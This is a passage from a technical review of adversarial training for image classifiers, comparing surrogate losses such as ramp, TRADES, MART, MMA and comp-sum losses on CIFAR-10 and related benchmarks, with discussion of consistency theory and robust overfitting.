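Suppose 10% of the data are minus points at −0.6 and 90% are plus points at 0.6, the budget is 0.5, and the score is x − t. The threshold t = 0 makes no adversarial errors, but every margin under attack is only 0.1, so the average ramp loss with ρ = 1 is 0.9. At t = −0.9, the plus points have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0, while the minus points are all misclassified with a loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.1. Minimizing the ramp loss therefore gives an adversarial accuracy of 90%, although 100% is possible. A smaller ρ or a larger scale for the scores would fix this here.

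Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with weights of length 1 and no constant term, no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for all data distributions, whether it uses the clean inputs or the worst perturbations. Their proof places points on a disk, labels them by which side of a line they are on, and then flips some labels, with a different probability on each side. The original line is still the best linear classifier for the adversarial 0-1 loss, but the flips lead any continuous surrogate to a line in a very different direction.

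They also found conditions under which the ramp loss does lead to the same optimum as the 0-1 loss. Roughly, the limited set of classifiers must contain one that minimises the loss at each input. If training uses the ramp loss on clean inputs, the ramp must also be wide enough. For these linear classifiers, a point survives an ℓ2 attack only if its clean margin is above ε. If the loss reached 0 at a margin ρ smaller than ε, a point with a margin between ρ and ε would have a loss of 0 but still fail under attack.

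Bao and colleagues illustrate the difference between the losses with a linear classifier on a small artificial data set. With a shifted ramp loss, 1.2% of the points were within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary, compared with 10.4% with a shifted hinge loss. However, the hinge classifier made fewer errors on clean data.

Zhong replaces the yes-or-no question of consistency with H-consistency bounds, where H is the limited set of classifiers. These limit how far a classifier's adversarial error can be above the lowest in H, given how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest in H. For worst-case convex losses and the worst-case sigmoid loss, Zhong proves that no useful bound of this kind can hold for all distributions. Most sets of classifiers used in practice satisfy the proof's assumptions. For the worst-case ramp loss, Zhong proves bounds for linear classifiers and networks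 with one hidden layer.

The positive bounds are consistent with the findings of Awasthi and colleagues because the bounds include a correction called the minimisability gap. The gap is the lowest average loss of any single classifier in H minus the average loss from picking the best classifier in H separately for each input. In the example with 10% minus points, the gap for the ramp loss is 0.1, since a separate threshold for each point would bring the loss to 0. A bound with this correction allows an adversarial error of 10% at the minimum of the ramp loss, which matches the actual error. The bounds are therefore most informative when H is rich enough to make the gap small.

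### More than two labels

The criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed, the uniqueness theorem and the repair by Li and Telgarsky all assume two labels. Li and Telgarsky list the extension to more than two labels as future work. Their repair doesn't carry over directly, because a classifier with, for example, ten labels has no single threshold to adjust. It would need a separate offset for each label's score, and the best combination of offsets is harder to find than a single threshold.

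Cross-entropy is still not adversarially consistent when there are more than two classes. Data with ten possible labels, for example, may contain only two of them, and the two-class counterexample then applies.

The simple argument for the ramp loss still works. Any classifier's scores can be changed to ρ for the label it predicts and 0 for all the others. Every correct prediction then has a margin of ρ and a loss of 0, and every wrong one has a margin of −ρ and a loss of 1. The lowest worst-case ramp loss again equals the lowest adversarial error, and the bound with a constant of 1 holds for any number of labels. The argument still requires that any classifier can be chosen and that the attacker finds the lowest margin.

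## How well do networks trained on margin losses and other surrogates do?

Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that follows the 0-1 loss more closely has raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about 3 percentage points in like-for-like comparisons. Extra training images have raised it by about 12 points. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

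### Three losses under the same conditions

The baseline is standard adversarial training with cross-entropy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 had an accuracy of 47.04% under Zhang and colleagues' 20-step gradient attack and 44.04% under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein ran in 2020. The TRADES network reached 56.61% and 53.08% on the same two tests, which made TRADES look more than 9 points better than cross-entropy.

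As the early-stopping experiments by Rice and colleagues suggested, most of that advantage disappears when networks are trained the same way with both losses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two network designs with cross-entropy, TRADES and MART (a later variant), each for 100 epochs against a 10-step attack. The designs were a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, a "wide" residual network with 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

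| Data set and network | Cross-entropy | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.28% | 46.98% | 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 48.18% | 49.33% | 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 21.26% | 23.05% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 23.70% | 25.51% | 23.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.42% | 14.80% | 16.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 18.79% | 18.20% | 19.31% |

TRADES is ahead by 1 to 3 points on the two CIFAR data sets, but it does worse than cross-entropy on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the figures don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

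The details of training can matter more than the loss. The original TRADES network, also a WRN-34-10, reached 53.08%, almost 4 points above the 49.33% in the table. No two losses in the same row differ by that much.

### What TRADES and MART minimise

TRADES starts from the split of adversarial error into clean error and boundary error. With two labels and a single score f, the attacker changes the prediction when f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. Boundary error is therefore like a 0-1 loss with the product f(x) × f(x + δ) in place of the margin, and Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth surrogate. For any number of labels, they use

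*TRADES loss = cross-entropy at x + β × (largest difference between the predictions at x and x + δ, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)*

The second term of the TRADES loss is also a cross-entropy. It compares the network's prediction at x + δ with its prediction at x instead of the true label. At δ = 0 the two predictions are the same and the term's gradient is 0, so the attack has to start from a small random perturbation. Because this term doesn't depend on the true label, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

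The weight β controls how much clean accuracy the network gives up. Zhang and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-18 with a 20-step attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 18 points. Increasing it further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points but raises adversarial accuracy by only 6.

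Because of this weight, TRADES doesn't always have the same optimum as the adversarial 0-1 loss. In the earlier example with alternating stripes, only a large enough β leads to the constant classifier, which has the higher adversarial accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on adversarial error that has the same form as the two-label version of their loss, and showed that no better bound of this kind holds for all data. They tested how tight it was by training a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. The measured error was only about 0.6%, and the bound was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher. They considered this difference very small, but it made the bound roughly twice the error.

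MART, which Wang, Zou and others introduced in 2020, uses an ordinary cross-entropy attack and changes only the defender's loss. If p is the probability of the true label, the loss is

*−ln p(x + δ) − ln(1 − highest wrong probability at x + δ) + β × (1 − p(x)) × (difference between the predictions at x and x + δ)*

The second term penalises the strongest wrong label, which also determines the margin. The factor 1 − p(x) gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. In the shared tests, these changes gained 1.6 points over cross-entropy on the ResNet-18 and 0.3 on the WRN-34-10.

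### Maximising the distance to the nearest error

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, tried to enlarge the distance d from each image to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. For images that the network labels correctly, their objective is to minimise

*max(d_max − d, 0)*

so training stops pushing once d reaches a chosen limit d_max. Misclassified images get an ordinary cross-entropy loss instead.

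Minimising this objective minimises the adversarial 0-1 loss averaged over all budgets up to d_max, rather than the loss at one budget. An attacker succeeds at every budget above d and fails at every budget below it. If d = 6/255 and d_max = 32/255, the attacker succeeds at 26/32, or 81%, of the budgets between 0 and d_max. This fraction equals the objective divided by d_max.

To increase d, the algorithm has to know how it depends on the network's parameters. Ding and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, improving the margin at the nearest error also moves that error further away. Each training step works as follows:

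1. Run projected gradient descent to find a direction in which the prediction gets worse.
2. Search along that direction for the point where the prediction changes.
3. If that point is closer than d_max, take a gradient step that improves the prediction there.

The gradient of the margin was unstable because it jumps when a different wrong label becomes the highest-scoring one. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores. The gradient of this smooth margin has the same direction as that of cross-entropy, so they used cross-entropy in step 3. They also had to add a cross-entropy loss on unperturbed images, because without it the loss around each image became so flat that the nearest error was hard to find with the attack.

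The table compares MMA training (d_max = 32/255) with TRADES and standard adversarial training at 8/255. The attack combined hundreds of runs of projected gradient descent, including some computed on other networks.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
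| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA does better than cross-entropy mainly at large budgets, as we would expect from a loss that averages over budgets. At 8/255 it has almost no advantage, and even that depends on the attack. Croce and Hein found that the MMA network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues. The MMA network is unusually resistant to cross-entropy attacks. Its accuracy is 50.12% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 41.74% against the targeted DLR loss, while the network by Mądry and colleagues gets 44.75% and 44.28%. Tests that use only cross-entropy attacks therefore overestimate MMA's robustness.

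### Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, started from a loss with a consistency guarantee and changed it until they could train with it. They work with a family they call comp-sum losses. Let u be the sum of e^(lead) over all wrong labels, where a label's lead is its score minus the true label's score. The losses are

*((1 + u)^(1 − τ) − 1) / (1 − τ)*

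For τ = 1 the formula becomes ln(1 + u), which is cross-entropy. For τ = 2 it becomes 1 − p, known as the mean absolute error, where p is again the probability of the true label.

To handle attacks, they replace each exponential with a ramp and take the worst case over all perturbations. They prove an H-consistency bound for this loss. But the ramp is not convex, so they don't train on it. Since the exponential is never below the ramp, and the ramp's slope has a fixed limit, they can bound the worst-case ramp loss from above by

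*comp-sum loss at x (scores divided by ρ) + ν × (largest distance between the leads at x and at x + δ)*

where ρ is the width of the ramp. This is the loss they train on. Like TRADES, it adds a penalty for changes in the network's output to a loss on the clean image.

The guarantee is weaker for this loss than for the ramp. It bounds the adversarial error in terms of the gap between the network's smooth loss and the lowest ramp loss. The lowest smooth loss can be well above the lowest ramp loss, so even a perfect minimiser of the smooth loss may not have the highest adversarial accuracy. The proof also requires ν to be at least √(K − 1)/ρ for K labels. This minimum is 3 for CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1. In the experiments, both ν and ρ were 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the loss used there.

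Those results were still slightly better than those for TRADES. Mao and colleagues copied the training procedure of a 2020 paper by Gowal, Qin and others, which had the best TRADES results without extra data. They trained for 400 epochs against a 10-step attack, with early stopping and averaging of the network's weights over time. The table gives means over three runs, with τ = 0.4 for the comp-sum loss on CIFAR-10.

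| Data set and network | TRADES, clean | Comp-sum, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | Comp-sum, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 84.50% | 55.19% | 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 85.59% | 56.70% | 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.16% | 57.05% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 63.10% | 29.93% | 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 93.98% | 57.84% | 58.13% |

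The CIFAR-10 gains of 0.6 to 0.7 points are larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.23 points. The gains looked about twice as large, at 1.4 to 1.5 points, under a weaker attack that took 40 steps on the margin. Mao and colleagues report similar results with other values of τ, including τ = 1, so the exact shape of the loss on the clean image seems to matter little.

In 2025, Zhong described these results as better than the state of the art, but that is true only of the comparison with TRADES without extra images. Networks trained with extra images had already passed 70% by 2023.

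### Can deep networks learn from a bounded loss?

Theory favours bounded losses such as the ramp, but both groups above avoided training deep networks on one. The MMA objective is bounded, since d can't fall below 0, but its slope is zero for misclassified images, and Ding and colleagues switched to cross-entropy for those. Mao and colleagues replaced the ramp with an exponential, which is steep for badly misclassified images.

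The flat part of the ramp loss would be a serious problem at the start of training. An untrained network with ten labels classifies about 10% of images correctly, and the attacker can probably make it wrong on nearly all of those. Almost every image would have a ramp loss of exactly 1 and a slope of 0. Training with cross-entropy first and switching to the ramp loss later would avoid this, because by then many images would have positive margins under attack.

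Mao and colleagues did train networks on the mean absolute error, which is bounded but never completely flat. With two labels it is the ordinary sigmoid loss. They trained a ResNet-34 without an attacker and chose the best of three initial step sizes for each loss. These are the clean accuracies:

| Data set | Cross-entropy (τ = 1) | τ = 1.5 | Mean absolute error (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.59% | 92.03% | 90.35% |
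| CIFAR-100 | 70.93% | 69.87% | 8.99% |

With 100 labels, the network barely learned when trained on the mean absolute error. The gradient of this loss is p times that of cross-entropy, and an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01. A larger step size can make up for small gradients overall, but not for the imbalance between images. Relative to an image with p = 0.5, one with p = 0.01 has a fiftieth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues also found this loss hard to optimise, and point out that its theoretical guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of labels. Attacks would probably make learning even harder, because they lower p.

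A steep loss doesn't guarantee that training will start, either. When Ding and colleagues used cross-entropy with a budget of 24/255, the network's clean accuracy stayed at 10.90%, about chance. It reached 58.36% when they raised the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs. A similar schedule might help with bounded losses, since a smaller budget leaves more images with positive margins.

### Does BETA-AT end robust overfitting?

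In BETA-AT, Robey and colleagues train the defender with cross-entropy but generate the perturbations with BETA, which attacks the margin once for each wrong label. They trained a ResNet-18 with several methods and compared each network's best checkpoint, chosen by early stopping, with its last.

They tested each version with five attacks, not including AutoAttack. The table uses the lowest of the five results for each version.

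| Training | Clean, best version | Adversarial, best version | Adversarial, last version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% | 4.2 points |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% | 2.4 points |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% | 3.7 points |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% | 0.4 points |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% | 0.2 points |
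| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% | 0.0 points |

With early stopping, BETA-AT is about as robust as the other methods. Without it, BETA-AT loses almost no robust accuracy, while the others lose 2 to 4 percentage points. These comparisons use each network's lowest accuracy across the attacks, and the Auto-PGD results alone would make the difference look smaller. Auto-PGD is normally a strong attack, but it reduced the last cross-entropy network's accuracy only to 42.62%, while a plain 40-step attack reduced it to 39.45%.

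Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss for the attacker.

The experiment doesn't establish that the benefit comes from the margin. The 10-step version of BETA-AT uses about nine times as many attack steps as the other 10-step methods in the table, and Robey and colleagues did not give the cross-entropy attack the same increase, for example by running it from nine starting points and keeping the worst result. The benefit could therefore come from a more thorough search. A network that has to withstand nine targeted attacks on every image may also memorise its training images more slowly, in which case overfitting would be delayed rather than prevented.

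A mismatch between losses is also an odd explanation for robust overfitting. It should reduce adversarial accuracy on the training images as well as on new ones, but in robust overfitting accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The explanation would be easy to test. With two labels, cross-entropy and the margin have the same worst perturbation, so robust overfitting should not occur in two-label problems if the attacker's loss is the cause.

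The main rival explanations are that the labels are too confident or that the network can't learn some images robustly. Gonçalves and colleagues cite work by Yu and others that attributes robust overfitting to hard labels, which give one class a probability of 100%. BETA-AT also uses hard labels and hardly overfits in this experiment, so hard labels alone can't be enough to cause overfitting. But if the right answer for a perturbed image is uncertain, the harm a hard label does may depend on which perturbation the attacker picks.

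A weaker attack could explain the result for the 5-step version, which has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest adversarial accuracy of the best versions, since robust overfitting is known to be milder when the perturbations are small. That explanation doesn't fit the 20-step version, which was the most robust network in the table and lost the least. The result is interesting, but it comes from one network design on one data set. A replication that gives every method the same amount of computation would be much stronger evidence.

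### How much of the progress came from the loss?

The highest adversarial accuracy on RobustBench is 75.28% in Bunzel's 2026 figures, 31 points above the 44.04% of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known estimate, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

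Comparing networks of the same design gives a rough idea of where the progress came from. The next table combines the results of Mao and colleagues with AutoAttack figures that Robey and colleagues list for older leaderboard entries. The 2021 network comes from a paper by Gowal, Rebuffi and others on training with generated images, and the 2023 networks from a paper by Wang, Pang and others on doing this with better diffusion models.

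| Network | Extra training images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | none | 55.19% |
| WRN-28-10, comp-sum loss | none | 55.79% |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES | none | 57.05% |
| WRN-28-10, 2021 | generated | 63.44% |
| WRN-28-10, 2023 | from better diffusion models | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16, 2023 | from better diffusion models | 70.69% |

Starting from the first row, a new loss adds 0.6 points, a network with about seven times as many parameters adds 1.9, and the images from better diffusion models add 12.1. The papers also differ in training length and other details, so the images may not account for all 12.1 points. However, the large gain that Rice and colleagues got from 500,000 extra images is also evidence that extra images help substantially.

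Using a larger network also helps more with extra images, adding 3.4 points compared with 1.9 without them. This suggests that a shortage of data was limiting the larger network, which fits the evidence that networks memorise their training images during adversarial training.

New losses still help somewhat. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues proposed adding two loss terms and a small module that can weaken or strengthen signals inside the network. One term penalises the network if its loss on attacked images is higher with weakened signals than with strengthened ones. On a ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%. Without that loss term, the gain shrank to 1.1 points, whereas switching the module off after training still left a 2.4-point gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the added terms changed training rather than from the module. Against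 a plain 20-step attack, the method appeared to gain 9.5 points, about three times as much as under AutoAttack.

The effect of compute is harder to isolate, because larger networks, more images and longer training all use more of it. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training takes more than ten times as much compute as ordinary training. The comp-sum loss uses about as much compute per epoch as TRADES, so its small gain requires almost no extra compute. BETA-AT with 10 steps uses far more compute than standard training with 10 steps, yet with early stopping it gains less than a point.
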